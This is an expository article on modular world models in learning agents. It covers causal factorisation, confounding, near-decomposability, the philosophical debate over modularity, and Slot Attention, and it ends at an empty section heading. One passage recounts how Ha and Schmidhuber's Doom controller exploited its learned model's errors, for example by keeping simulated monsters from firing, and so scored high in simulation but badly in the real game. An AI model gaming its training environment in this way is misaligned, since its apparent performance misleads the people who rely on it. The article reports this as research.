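# Stable modular world models in learning agents: what it means for a system to represent its environment in separable parts

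## What a world model is and what it means to divide one into parts

A world model is a learned internal model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. A robot with a world model can compare several ways of pushing an object before moving. The term is used mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from reward by trial and error. Researchers in video generation, robotics and cognitive science also use it, sometimes with different meanings. Researchers have repeatedly proposed building world models from separable parts, with roughly one part for each object or rule of the environment. They hope that when something in the environment changes, only the corresponding part of the model will need to change.

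### Basic definitions

An agent rarely observes the full state of its environment. What it has at time $t$ is a history of observations and actions, $h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t)$. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, writes the model as two functions. One compresses the history into a latent state, the internal variables in which the model summarises the present situation:

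$$z_t = \phi(h_t)$$

The other is the transition model, which gives a probability for each possible next latent state once the agent has picked an action:

$$p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

The agent can feed the predicted state back into the model with another action, and repeating this produces a rollout, a sequence of imagined states. Errors in each prediction carry into the next, and *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding errors among the field's persistent problems. When a real observation arrives, the agent recomputes $z$ from the longer history and makes new predictions from it.

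Researchers disagree about what else a world model needs. *WorldFoundry* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026) requires a persistent state, so that an intervention leaves a trace that constrains later predictions. Plausible images are not evidence of such a state, because a video generator can produce a series of convincing frames and still get a block's location wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions under limited computing resources, which seems to exclude a model of a website or a board game. The disagreement causes practical problems because, as Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic World Modeling*, a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it improves task performance. Progress by one measure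 is then little evidence of progress by the other.

### From Craik to Ha and Schmidhuber

The idea of a world model is much older than the technology. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thought works by imitating external processes, as some machines do. One of Craik's examples is Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like a tide but combines oscillations so that its output follows the water level. The machine and the sea share a "relation-structure". An organism that carried a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arose.

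*Business World Model* (2026) traces a similar thesis in control theory to Conant and Ashby, who argued in 1970 that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. By 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber had described a neural controller with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) later made the term popular in deep learning. Its agent combines a vision network that compresses each video frame into a short vector (32 numbers in the car-racing game), a recurrent network that predicts the next vector, and a very small controller. At car racing, the controller averaged 632 points with the vision network alone and 906 when it also used the recurrent network's memory. An average of 900 counts as solving the game.

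In a second experiment, based on the shooter Doom, they trained the controller entirely inside the learned model and then moved it to the real game, where it survived about 1,100 time steps when the task required 750. This worked only after they made the model's predictions fairly random. With less randomness, the controller exploited the model's mistakes, for instance by moving in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. At the least random setting, it scored 2,086 inside the model but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play.

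*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that their vision network processes one frame at a time and has no memory. The latent state $z_t$ defined above therefore corresponds to their frame vector combined with the recurrent network's hidden state. Although the agent has three components, its world model is monolithic because it has one undivided latent state and one undivided transition model. No part of the model represents a particular monster, and the model could not keep track of how many monsters there were.

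### A finger, two blocks and a lamp

A small example makes the alternatives easier to compare. A robot finger slides along a track and pushes block A, which may run into block B, while a lamp above the table brightens and dims. A camera films all this. Let $F$, $A$ and $B$ be positions along the track, in units such that two neighbours touch when they are 1 apart, and let $L$ be the brightness of the lamp. If the finger pushes slowly and nothing slides on by itself, the environment follows four rules:

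$$F_{t+1} = F_t + a_t$$
$$A_{t+1} = \max(A_t,\; F_{t+1} + 1)$$
$$B_{t+1} = \max(B_t,\; A_{t+1} + 1)$$
$$L_{t+1} = g(L_t)$$

Each line is a mechanism, a rule that determines one variable's next value from the things that directly influence it. The finger affects block B only through block A. The lamp changes almost every pixel in the image but does not move any objects.

### Four senses of "divided"

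The most familiar kind of division is a factored state. Kim writes it as $z_t = (z_t^1, \dots, z_t^n)$, where each component describes one object or property. Researchers call the components slots when they are vectors meant to represent objects. In this example, the state would have four components, one for the finger, one for each of the two blocks and one for the lamp.

Separate mechanisms require a transition model made of modules, so that an engineer can change one and leave the rest alone. A model can have a factored state without separate mechanisms, for example if one large network takes in all four components and returns four new ones. If somebody glues block B to the table, the state still has a component for B, but the network contains no separable rule for B that anyone could replace, and retraining it on glued blocks may spoil its predictions for A. A model can also have separate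 mechanisms without a factored state. It might store the four quantities scrambled together, unscramble them at each step, apply four separate rules and scramble the results again.

"Modular" can also describe a network's wiring, meaning that few connections run between its units. Sparse wiring is at best a hint that the mechanisms are separate. A network stripped of nine tenths of its connections could still process information about the blocks and the lamp through the same few units. A densely connected network can also compute a function in which the lamp has no effect on B, because the lamp's contributions cancel out.

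In the weakest sense, a world model is divided into parts if information about each part is present and readable. Suppose a model stores the positions of two blocks as $z_1 = A + B$ and $z_2 = B - A$. A simple readout, $(z_1 + z_2)/2$, recovers B's position perfectly. With A at 2 and B at 6, the stored values are 8 and 4. Raising $z_1$ from 8 to 10 moves both blocks, putting A at 3 and B at 7. The readout is therefore enough to show that the model represents block B, but not that changing one stored value would move B alone.

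Kim makes part of this distinction by separating object-centric models, which factor the state, from causal models, which aim to capture how interventions change the state. Kim also warns that factoring helps most when the components match the causal units of the environment, which they may not do in cluttered scenes or with deformable objects and fluids.

### Why division is a matter of degree

Real systems seldom divide into fully independent parts. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classic account of systems that almost do. It uses the example of a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly, whose walls between rooms insulate well, and whose partitions between the cubicles in each room insulate poorly. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room reach about the same temperature after several hours, though the rooms may still differ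 widely. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

Simon puts the rates of heat flow between cubicles in a matrix. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number $\varepsilon$. Such a system is nearly decomposable. In the short run each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the long-run behavior.

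Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each, and every cubicle backs on to one in the other room. Heat flows at a rate of 1 per hour through the partition between cubicles and 0.01 per hour through the wall between the rooms. A temperature gap inside a room then halves in about 21 minutes, while a gap between the rooms takes about 35 hours to halve.

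The number of parts in this building depends on the threshold $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is between 0.01 and 1, each of the two rooms is a part, but if it is below 0.01, the whole building is a single part. The choice of threshold depends on how long a period one cares about and how much error one can accept. Designers of a modular world model make the same choice, whether or not they do so explicitly.

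The blocks fit Simon's picture imperfectly. Heat leaks through a wall constantly but weakly, whereas the blocks interact rarely but strongly. They have no influence on each other until they touch, and then A's position determines B's. Simon's looser "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, still applies to them. If someone glues A to B, a model gains nothing from having a separate component for each block.

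### Four senses of "stable"

"Stable" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that each part keeps describing the same thing over time. If the third component describes block B when a rollout begins, it should still describe B after the robot's arm has temporarily hidden the block from the camera. A model that stops representing hidden objects may still produce plausible observations, but in Kim's view it fails to model a stable world.

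It can also mean that a mechanism stays valid when something else changes. If the lamp dims, the finger still pushes block A exactly as before. Causal theory starts from this assumption. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) assume that every mechanism is invariant unless somebody intervenes on it. A learned rule may not be invariant. If a network has learned that A moves when the pixels beside it turn a certain shade, its rule for A fails in dim light, even though the environment's rule still holds.

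A third meaning concerns whether repeated training produces the same parts. If a researcher trains the same model twice from different random starting points, the first run may produce one component for each block, and the second may produce one component for both blocks and another for their shadows. The two models could predict equally well. A model is identifiable when the data and assumptions determine its parts, up to harmless relabelling.

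Engineers often use "stable" to mean that training does not collapse. Some world models learn by predicting the next latent state, with a loss that measures the distance between the predicted state and the encoded one. An encoder that turns every history into the same vector brings that loss to zero but is useless. Avoiding this collapse does not guarantee the other kinds of stability, since a training run can go smoothly and still produce components that swap blocks halfway through a rollout.

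### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

Much of the interest in separable parts comes from the kinds of question they might help answer. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues associate with seeing, doing and imagining.

An observational question is about what one thing indicates about another, such as how likely block B is to be moving if the lamp is bright. An interventional question is about what would happen if someone changed something, such as turning the lamp up or holding block A still. Pearl writes such an intervention as $do(X = x)$. A counterfactual question is about how one particular past case would have gone if something had been different. For example, if block B moved on this trial, would it still have moved if the finger had stopped one unit earlier? Answering this requires using whatever the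 actual trial revealed about hidden facts, such as how slippery this block was.

A model can succeed at one of these levels and fail at another when two variables share a common cause, called a confounder. Suppose that on the rig that produced the training videos, a single switch starts the finger's motor and turns up the lamp. Brightness then predicts motion very well. A model that relies on brightness will be right on every video, but it will wrongly predict motion when a technician turns up the lamp by hand.

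More video from the same rig would not help. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, data from one level leave questions at higher levels undetermined for almost all causal models (all but a set of measure zero). Someone who knows part of the causal structure, for instance that the switch exists and what it controls, can sometimes work out the effect of an intervention from observations.

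An agent that acts has an advantage over one that only watches, because its own freely chosen actions are interventions. It can therefore learn from experience what would happen if it pushed harder. It may still have no information about interventions it cannot perform, such as gluing down block B.

### What a latent state is sufficient for

Kim argues that how much a latent state has to retain depends on what the state is for, and spells this out in three propositions.

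The ideal case is an exact belief state, $b_t = p(s_t \mid h_t)$, which gives the probability of every true state of the environment given the whole history. An agent with this belief state and correct models of transitions, observations and rewards can predict future observations and work out the best action for any reward that depends on the true state. The belief state does not have to be divided into parts for this, so a monolithic model can in principle be all an agent needs for prediction and control.

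Learned states fall short of the ideal, so it matters what they leave out. Kim's second proposition is that a state sufficient for prediction need not be sufficient for control. Suppose a sign shows green or red at the start of each trial and never appears again. The agent earns a reward for moving block B if the sign was green, and for leaving B alone if it was red. A latent state can drop the colour and still predict every later camera image perfectly, because no later image depends on it. Two histories that differ only in the colour then lead to the same latent state, so the agent cannot tell from that state whether to move B.

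A model can also support strong play without reconstructing what the system observes. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero predicts rewards, values and moves instead, and Zidan and colleagues describe its play at Go, chess, shogi and Atari games as superhuman.

The remaining proposition is that passive prediction does not determine what would happen under alternative actions, as the lamp and switch example shows. (Kim calls questions about alternative actions counterfactual, but in Pearl's scheme they are interventional.) To answer such questions, a model needs data that include actions, causal assumptions, or some structure that limits what it can learn. Kim derives all three propositions from standard results, so there is little reason to doubt them. However, they concern only what is guaranteed, not how often trained networks go wrong in these ways.

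Separating a world model into parts might help when the rules of the environment change. Gluing block B to the table changes the transition model, so a perfect belief about the current state is not enough to predict what follows. The rule for B must change while the rules for the other three blocks stay the same, which is easy if the rule for B is a module and may be hard if it is not. Kim proposes to test this by comparing monolithic models with object-centric and causal ones on interventions absent from training, using the same amount of computation. Kim expects the monolithic models to handle changes of action that appeared in training, but to do much worse with interventions on new objects and with delayed effects. If they did as well as the other models, the case for explicit structure would be overstated.

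## Why separate mechanisms can answer interventional questions

If a model has separate mechanisms, a simple way to answer an interventional question is to replace the mechanism that the intervention overrides, keep all the others, and run the model forward. Causal theory gives exact conditions under which this method works, and they require more than a model with several parts.

### Structural causal models and causal Bayesian networks

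Bareinboim and colleagues define a structural causal model by four ingredients. The first is a set of background variables $U$, whose values come from outside the model, and the second is a probability distribution $P(U)$ over them. The other two are the modelled variables $V_1, \dots, V_n$ and one function for each of them:

$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

Here $pa_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $V_i$, the modelled variables that directly influence it, and $u_i$ stands for the background variables that also directly influence it. The arrow means assignment, so it runs only one way. The function $f_i$ is the mechanism for $V_i$.

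Suppose that influence never runs in a circle and that the background variables are independent of one another. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable. To see why, list the variables with causes before effects. The chain rule of probability turns $P(v_1, \dots, v_n)$ into a product of terms $P(v_i \mid v_1, \dots, v_{i-1})$. But $V_i$ depends only on its parents and on $u_i$, which is independent of everything earlier in the list, so once the parents are known the other earlier variables add no information:

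$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

A causal Bayesian network keeps the graph of arrows and these conditional probabilities but drops the functions behind them. *Inequality Constraints in Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (2012) distinguishes a probabilistic reading of the graph, in which the graph shows which variables are independent given which others, from a causal reading, in which each arrow stands for an influence. An ordinary Bayesian network has only the probabilistic reading.

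### Deleting a factor

The intervention $do(X = x)$ replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$. Every other function stays as it was, and so does $P(U)$. Running the same derivation again therefore gives the same factor $P(v_i \mid pa_i)$ for every variable except $X$, whose factor becomes 1 when $X$ equals $x$ and 0 otherwise. For any outcome in which $X = x$:

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n \mid do(X = x)) = \prod_{V_i \neq X} P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

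This is the truncated factorisation. It differs from ordinary conditioning, which keeps the factor for $X$ and divides everything by $P(x)$. Conditioning therefore multiplies the probability of each outcome by an extra weight, $P(x \mid pa_X) / P(x)$, which is large when the causes of $X$ make $x$ likely. The truncated factorisation omits this weight because setting $X = x$, unlike observing it, gives no evidence about the causes of $X$.

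The derivation depends on leaving every other function alone, which assumes that one mechanism in the world can be changed without changing the rest. This assumption is called modularity or autonomy. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) calls it foundational because without it there is no do-calculus, Pearl's rules for turning statements about interventions into statements about observations. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues trace the idea to early work by the economist Trygve Haavelmo in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021). They also credit a version to Herbert Simon, who held that the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention.

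### A hidden slope

In this example, seeing a push and setting one give different probabilities that a block moves. A table is tilted half the time, and no camera or sensor records the tilt. A human operator can feel the tilt, and pushes a block with probability 0.9 when the table is tilted and 0.1 when it is flat. A pushed block moves with probability 0.9 when the table is tilted and 0.5 when it is flat. The counts below are those expected in 1,000 trials, first with the operator deciding whether to push and then with a push on every trial.

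| | Operator's pushes | Of these, block moves | Pushes on every trial | Of these, block moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 450 | 405 | 500 | 450 |
| Flat | 50 | 25 | 500 | 250 |
| Total | 500 | 430 | 1,000 | 700 |

In the operator's log, a block moves after 430 of 500 pushes, so $P(\text{move} \mid \text{push}) = 0.86$. The truncated factorisation deletes the operator's habit and keeps the other two factors:

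$$P(\text{move} \mid do(\text{push})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

The gap comes entirely from the extra weight on slopes. A push is 1.8 times as likely on a slope as overall (0.9 against 0.5), so slopes are over-represented by that factor among the logged pushes.

Confounding can even reverse the apparent sign of an effect. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, simulate people who choose their own dose of aspirin. People with worse headaches take more, so larger doses go with longer headaches in the simulated data, although the aspirin shortens every headache. In the extreme case, a hidden cause fully determines both variables. If $X$ and $Y$ both copy a hidden coin that lands heads with probability $p$, observing that $X$ is heads makes $Y$ certain to be heads, while setting $X$ to heads leaves the probability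 that $Y$ is heads at $p$. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that the observational and interventional probabilities differ in this case.

If the log recorded the slope, an analyst could recover 0.70 by averaging the two success rates with equal weights. Without that record, a model with no slope, in which a push moves a block 86% of the time, fits the log equally well.

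Randomising the pushes solves the problem without any knowledge of the slope. If a coin flip decides each push, pushes are equally likely on the flat and on the slope, and the observed rate converges to 0.70. More generally, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), an action that sets $X$ counts as $do(X = x)$ if the agent's control signal determines $X$ independently of its usual causes. Agents often violate this condition. A trained policy reacts to what it observes, and if it reacts to something missing from the world model's latent state, the agent's experience is confounded in the same way as the operator's log.

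### Why factors alone are not enough

A model can have separate factors without being causal. Suppose a lamp and a motor are both on in 40% of video frames, both off in 40%, and each on alone in 10%. One model has an arrow from lamp to motor. In this model, the lamp is on half the time, and the motor is on with probability 0.8 when the lamp is on and 0.2 when the lamp is off. A second model swaps the lamp and motor but keeps the same numbers. Both models give the same frequencies. For example, the probability that both devices are on is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ in each.

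Now someone switches the lamp on by hand. In both models, this deletes the lamp's factor. In the lamp-to-motor model, the motor then runs with probability 0.8. In the motor-to-lamp model, the motor's factor does not depend on the lamp, so the motor still runs with probability 0.5. An engineer could edit the two factors separately in either model, but at most one of the models has factors that match the mechanisms.

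Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point with storks and human birth rates, which are correlated across Europe. Storks could bring babies, babies could attract storks, or economic development could affect both, and the observed frequencies of the two variables cannot distinguish these explanations. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that a modeller can choose freely among graphs that encode the same independences as long as the graph is used only to encode independence. The choice matters once the graph is also used to work out the effects of interventions. More recently, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studied models that fit the same history but predict different effects of interventions, and quantified how far one has to go beyond the observed data to resolve the difference.

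World models have one advantage here because they predict forwards in time. The next state cannot cause the present one, so the direction of causation between them is known. Time order does not help identify influences within a single step or hidden common causes. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, notes that even a correct table of how actions change the state need not reveal the causal relations between components of the state at the same moment.

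### Which questions need modularity

Many interventional questions, such as what a robot's own pushes will do, do not require separate mechanisms. If an agent has tried all its actions at random in every state, a monolithic transition model fitted to that experience estimates $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, do(a_t))$ directly. The model can then predict the effect of any one of those actions and, when rolled out, the effects of sequences of them.

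Interventions on parts of the environment that no action touches are harder. Suppose the table now has a tilt sensor, and a technician is about to level the table permanently. In a model with separate mechanisms, this replaces the factor for the slope and leaves the rule for how pushed blocks move unchanged. The prediction for a push drops from 0.70 to 0.5. A monolithic model that never received the sensor reading has learned only the average, 0.70, and nothing in it corresponds to levelling the table. If it did receive the reading, it could answer this question by treating the level table as another flat trial. It would have more trouble if the technician instead installed a motor that tilts the table whenever the block moves, because that replaces the rule for the slope itself. The new rule must come from the technician or from new data, since modularity guarantees only that the old rules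 for everything else still hold.

The other hard case is a new combination of interventions, such as moving two objects at once when the agent has moved each many times but never both together. With separate mechanisms, the agent can predict the result without new data by deleting two factors instead of one. A monolithic network may also predict the result correctly, since neural networks often generalise beyond their training examples, but its construction doesn't guarantee this.

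Modelling objects separately can greatly reduce how much a system has to learn. Take three objects that never interact, each with ten possible states and a deterministic rule. A single table for the whole system needs an entry for each of the $10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ joint states, while three separate modules need 10 entries each. Ten observations are enough to fill the modules if each object is in a different state every time, and the modules then correctly predict what follows each of the other 990 joint states. If one object's rule changes for all ten of its states, its module needs 10 new entries, but all 1,000 entries in the joint table are out of date because each includes that object's next state. With probabilistic rules, the gap widens to 270 free probabilities for the modules and 999,000 for the joint table.

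The saving shrinks when the objects interact. If each object's next state also depends on one neighbour, each module has 100 rows. If it depends on both of the others, each module has 1,000 rows, as many as the joint table. Unlike a table, a monolithic neural network may also find the regularity on its own from far fewer than 1,000 examples. The calculation therefore shows what separation can save in principle, but it is weak evidence of how much separation saves in any given network.

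Separate mechanisms also do not answer every counterfactual question. Suppose that on a flat table a block moves half the time whether the finger pushes with its tip or its side. One possible explanation is that a hidden patch of oil determines whether the block moves, so a block that moved for the tip would also have moved for the side. Another is that half of the blocks respond only to the tip and half only to the side, so a block that moved for the tip would have stayed put for the side. Both explanations predict the same probability of movement under every intervention, but they imply opposite answers about what would have happened on a particular trial. A causal Bayesian network cannot distinguish them, but a structural causal model can, because it specifies how the background variables enter each function. Nayebi proves that knowing the effect of every action exactly does not in general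 supply this information.

### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

Modularity means that one can change a mechanism without changing the others. Schölkopf and colleagues add two stronger claims about how the world usually behaves, and much of the case for modular learning depends on them.

Across weather stations, average temperature varies with altitude because altitude affects temperature. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature differ too. But the temperature to expect at a given altitude, $P(T \mid A)$, should be nearly the same in both countries, because the same physics produces it. There is no similar reason to expect $P(A \mid T)$ to be the same. The *independent causal mechanisms* principle generalises this to say that a system's mechanisms are autonomous modules that neither influence nor inform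 one another. Not influencing one another is modularity, meaning that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. Not informing one another means that knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. To make this second condition precise, each mechanism can be written as a string of bits. Two mechanisms are independent in this sense if compressing their strings together saves no space over compressing them separately.

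Variables can depend on each other even when the mechanisms that produce them are separate. Temperature depends strongly on altitude, although the process that raised the Alps is unrelated to the physics that makes air colder at higher altitudes.

Schölkopf and colleagues infer from the principle that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few of the causal factors, which they call the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis. In a non-causal factorisation the same change tends to disturb many or all of the factors. In the hidden-slope example, if the operator moves to a site where only one table in ten slopes, the only number that changes in the causal factorisation is the probability of a slope, which falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The effect of a push can then be calculated directly as $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.54$. In the reverse factorisation, $P(\text{push})\,P(\text{slope}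 \mid \text{push})$, all three numbers change. The probability of a push falls from 0.5 to 0.18, the probability of a slope given a push from 0.9 to 0.5, and the probability of a slope given no push from 0.1 to about 0.01. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) presents this as a main argument for the efficiency of causal models, since only part of the model needs adapting after a distribution shift.

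The hypothesis describes what usually happens, but mechanisms that involve people, or anything else that adapts, often respond to one another. If the site manager brings in heavier blocks, the rule for how blocks move changes, and an operator who notices will probably push differently too. The hypothesis also depends on having the right variables. Nudging a camera changes only the viewpoint when the variables are objects and a viewpoint, but it changes nearly every variable when they are pixels. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that most work on causality takes the variables as given, and they regard finding them in raw data as a central unsolved problem.

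### Do real systems have separable mechanisms?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether modularity belongs to causation itself or only to some convenient systems. Daniel Hausman and James Woodward gave the best-known defence of the first view in a 1999 paper, starting from the connection between causes and manipulation. Knowing that barometers fall before storms is enough for a spectator, but someone who wants to prevent storms needs to know whether tampering with the barometer would help. If causal claims are about what would happen under such manipulations, it must be possible, at least in principle, to manipulate a cause without disturbing the rest of the system except through that cause's own effects. Hausman and Woodward also argued that modularity supports the causal Markov condition, the rule that a variable is independent of everything it does not affect once its direct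 causes are known. That rule justifies the product of factors at the start of the derivation.

Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, replies that many ordinary machines are not modular. In a toaster, a moving lever pushes up the rack and also breaks the heating circuit. The rack is fixed to the lever, so no separate cause could move the rack alone. Yet the lever plainly causes the rack to move. Cartwright also describes a device that works only in a vacuum and sits inside a sealed case, so nobody can reach one part without disturbing all of them. If causation required modularity, then either no one could build such a device or its parts would not really cause anything, and neither conclusion is attractive.

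Hausman replies that two effects seldom share *all* their causes. The bolt that holds the rack to the lever also helps cause the rack's movement and has nothing to do with the circuit, so one could interfere with the bolt. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes the object this kind of toaster. In her view, the bolt explains why the toaster obeys its causal laws and is not itself a cause operating under them.

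Woodward also argues that modularity explains why experiments are such a good guide to causes. Cartwright agrees that modularity makes experiments easier, and has proved this for linear deterministic systems in which every effect has an independent cause of its own. But experimenters often manage without it. For example, a pill affects patients through both the drug and their expectations, so doctors give other patients a dummy pill and subtract their recovery rate. If 60% recover with the drug and 50% with the dummy, the drug itself accounts for 10 percentage points, even though the doctors had no way to give it without also affecting expectations.

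In *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two*, Cartwright later extended the criticism of modularity to the causal Markov condition and to the argument connecting them. Hausman and Woodward (2004) conceded in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* that the criticism had exposed gaps in their argument. They rebuilt it, though some of the objections did not persuade them.

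Cartwright seems right that modularity is not part of what "cause" means. The toaster shows that causes can operate in a system whose effects cannot each be changed independently. This matters less for world models than it might appear. Cartwright's main target is the claim that every effect, within the system as it stands, has a cause it shares with no other effect. The truncated factorisation instead requires that one could replace a law and leave the other laws in force. Cartwright sets this version aside in the 2001 paper while doubting that it holds everywhere. The toaster does allow some changes of this kind, since a person with a screwdriver can unbolt the rack. A learned model needs its mechanisms to be separable, at least roughly, only for the interventions that someone will actually make.

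It is easy to misjudge which mechanisms an intervention changes. In the example of the finger and the two blocks, gluing block B to the table at position 6 changes the behaviour of all three, although it looks like a change to B's rule alone. A's rule depends only on A and the finger, so if only B's rule is edited, the finger in the model pushes A straight through B. A real block A would stop at 5, and the finger would stop behind it. The original rules were adequate while everything slid freely, because nothing then depended on B pushing back.

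One repair is to include the forces between the blocks, which act in both directions. The graph of influences then contains a cycle, and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that the absence of cycles is fundamental to this kind of reasoning and that causal effects are harder to estimate when there are cycles. Another repair is to use very short time steps, so that each block's next position depends only on the positions and velocities a moment earlier. Schölkopf and colleagues observe that if a set of differential equations describes the physical mechanisms correctly, one can read the causal structure from it in this way. Whether gluing B is then a local change depends on how the modeller writes the rules for contact.

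One can also make modularity true by definition, by counting a change to B as an intervention only if it leaves the other mechanisms undisturbed. The model then doesn't cover experiments that disturb another mechanism, so they can't refute it, but it also can't predict what the glue will do.

### Reducing interventions to ordinary probability

Researchers also disagree about whether interventions need a special theory. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that observational data almost always leave interventional questions open, and this theorem is often read as showing that causal claims cannot be reduced to claims about probability. *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models* (Mohseni, 2025) disputes this and presents a general reduction within structural causal models. According to Nayebi, a related manuscript by Herrmann, Mohseni and colleagues (2026) explores how to reduce interventional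 reasoning to probabilistic reasoning over a richer set of variables.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues illustrate such extra variables with the aspirin example. They use a single joint distribution over two worlds, the observed one, where people choose their own doses, and another where somebody assigns the dose. Each world has its own variables for severity, dose and headache length, but both share the parameters that govern how severity and dose affect the headache. Standard probability theory then gives the effect of assigning a dose, and the *do* notation becomes a convenient shorthand.

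Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, reaches a similar result by a shorter route. To learn that someone has *made* $X$ equal to $x$ is to learn more than that $X$ equals $x$, since one also learns that the background circumstances are whatever they were before. When the causal model is known, it is enough to hold fixed the direct causes of $X$ and then average over them. For the hidden slope this means

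$$\sum_{s} P(\text{move} \mid \text{push}, s)\, P(s) = 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

which is the truncated factorisation's answer. The formula fails if the operator never pushes on the flat, because $P(\text{move} \mid \text{push}, \text{flat})$ is then undefined.

These reductions are mathematically convincing, but they still depend on modularity. The two-world model assumes that the headache responds to severity and dose in the same way in both worlds, which is a modularity assumption. Huber's formula requires knowing that the slope is what influences the operator. The reductions are also consistent with the theorem Bareinboim and colleagues proved, which concerns what one can learn from data on the original variables without such assumptions. A learner that has only the operator's log of pushes and movements still cannot choose between 0.86 and 0.70.

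## Dividing the state into objects

The rules for the finger, the two blocks and the lamp used four variables that were given in advance, but a camera supplies only pixels. A world model with a factored state must group those pixels into objects, usually without object labels. The common approach is to train a network to encode an image as a small set of vectors, called slots, and rebuild the image from them.

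### From an image to slots

Most current systems build on Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A convolutional network first turns the image into feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, each describing a small region and its position. The method then draws the starting values of $K$ slots $s_1, \dots, s_K$ at random from a single learned distribution. The slots need different starting values because they share the same parameters, so two that started out identical would stay identical.

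Each round begins by scoring how well every feature matches every slot. With $k$, $q$ and $v$ as learned linear maps into $D$ dimensions, the score and the resulting attention weight are

$$M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad \text{attn}_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over slots, so each feature's weights across the slots add up to 1. Ordinary attention normalises over the features instead, so each slot's weights across the image add up to 1.

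Some invented scores show why this matters. Suppose a feature from block A scores 3 with slot 1 and 2 with slot 2, while a feature from block B scores 1 with both. Under ordinary attention, slot 1 puts 88% of its weight on A and slot 2 puts 73% on A, so both slots mainly describe A. Normalising over slots, A's feature gives 0.73 to slot 1 and 0.27 to slot 2, and B's feature gives 0.5 to each. Each slot then takes a weighted average of the features:

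$$u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{attn}_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \text{attn}_{lj}}\, v(x_i)$$

Slot 1's average is now 59% A, and slot 2's is 65% B. The slots compete in the sense that when one gains weight on a feature, the others lose that weight. A small recurrent network updates each slot from its average $u_j$, and the next round starts from the updated slots. Locatello and colleagues trained with three rounds. After the first round, a slot often still mixed parts of several objects, but by the second the slots had begun to specialise.

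During training, a decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, and the masks determine how to blend the pictures into one image. The loss is the squared difference between this image and the original, with no term for objects. Slots probably come to represent single objects because it is easier to describe one plain block in a short vector than halves of two different blocks.

In synthetic scenes with up to six simple solid shapes, the masks scored 98.8 on an index of agreement with the true objects, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An ordinary network that produced the slots in a fixed order scored 60.4.

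### Video and pretrained features

A world model also needs each slot to describe the same object from one frame to the next. If the slots started from new random values in every frame, their order would be arbitrary each time. *SlotFormer* (Wu, Dvornik and colleagues, 2022) describes how SAVi, a video version of Slot Attention, addresses this. A small Transformer uses the slots from one frame to produce starting values for the next, and Slot Attention then corrects those values using the new image. The slot that described block B therefore starts close to a description of block B, although slots can still swap objects, for example when one object passes behind another.

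Real footage was harder to divide into objects. Locatello and colleagues expected their method to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures, where rebuilding every pixel takes a lot of detail that has little to do with objects. Later systems therefore rebuild the features of a large pretrained vision network instead. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) uses DINOv2, which turns an image into 256 patch vectors, and trains seven slots to reproduce them. Patches of the same object tend to have similar DINOv2 features, so the features already provide much of the grouping. VideoSAUR extends the idea to real-world video by training slots to predict which patches of a later frame will resemble each patch of the current one. This adds a motion cue, because the patches of one object usually move together.

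### One step of an object-based transition model

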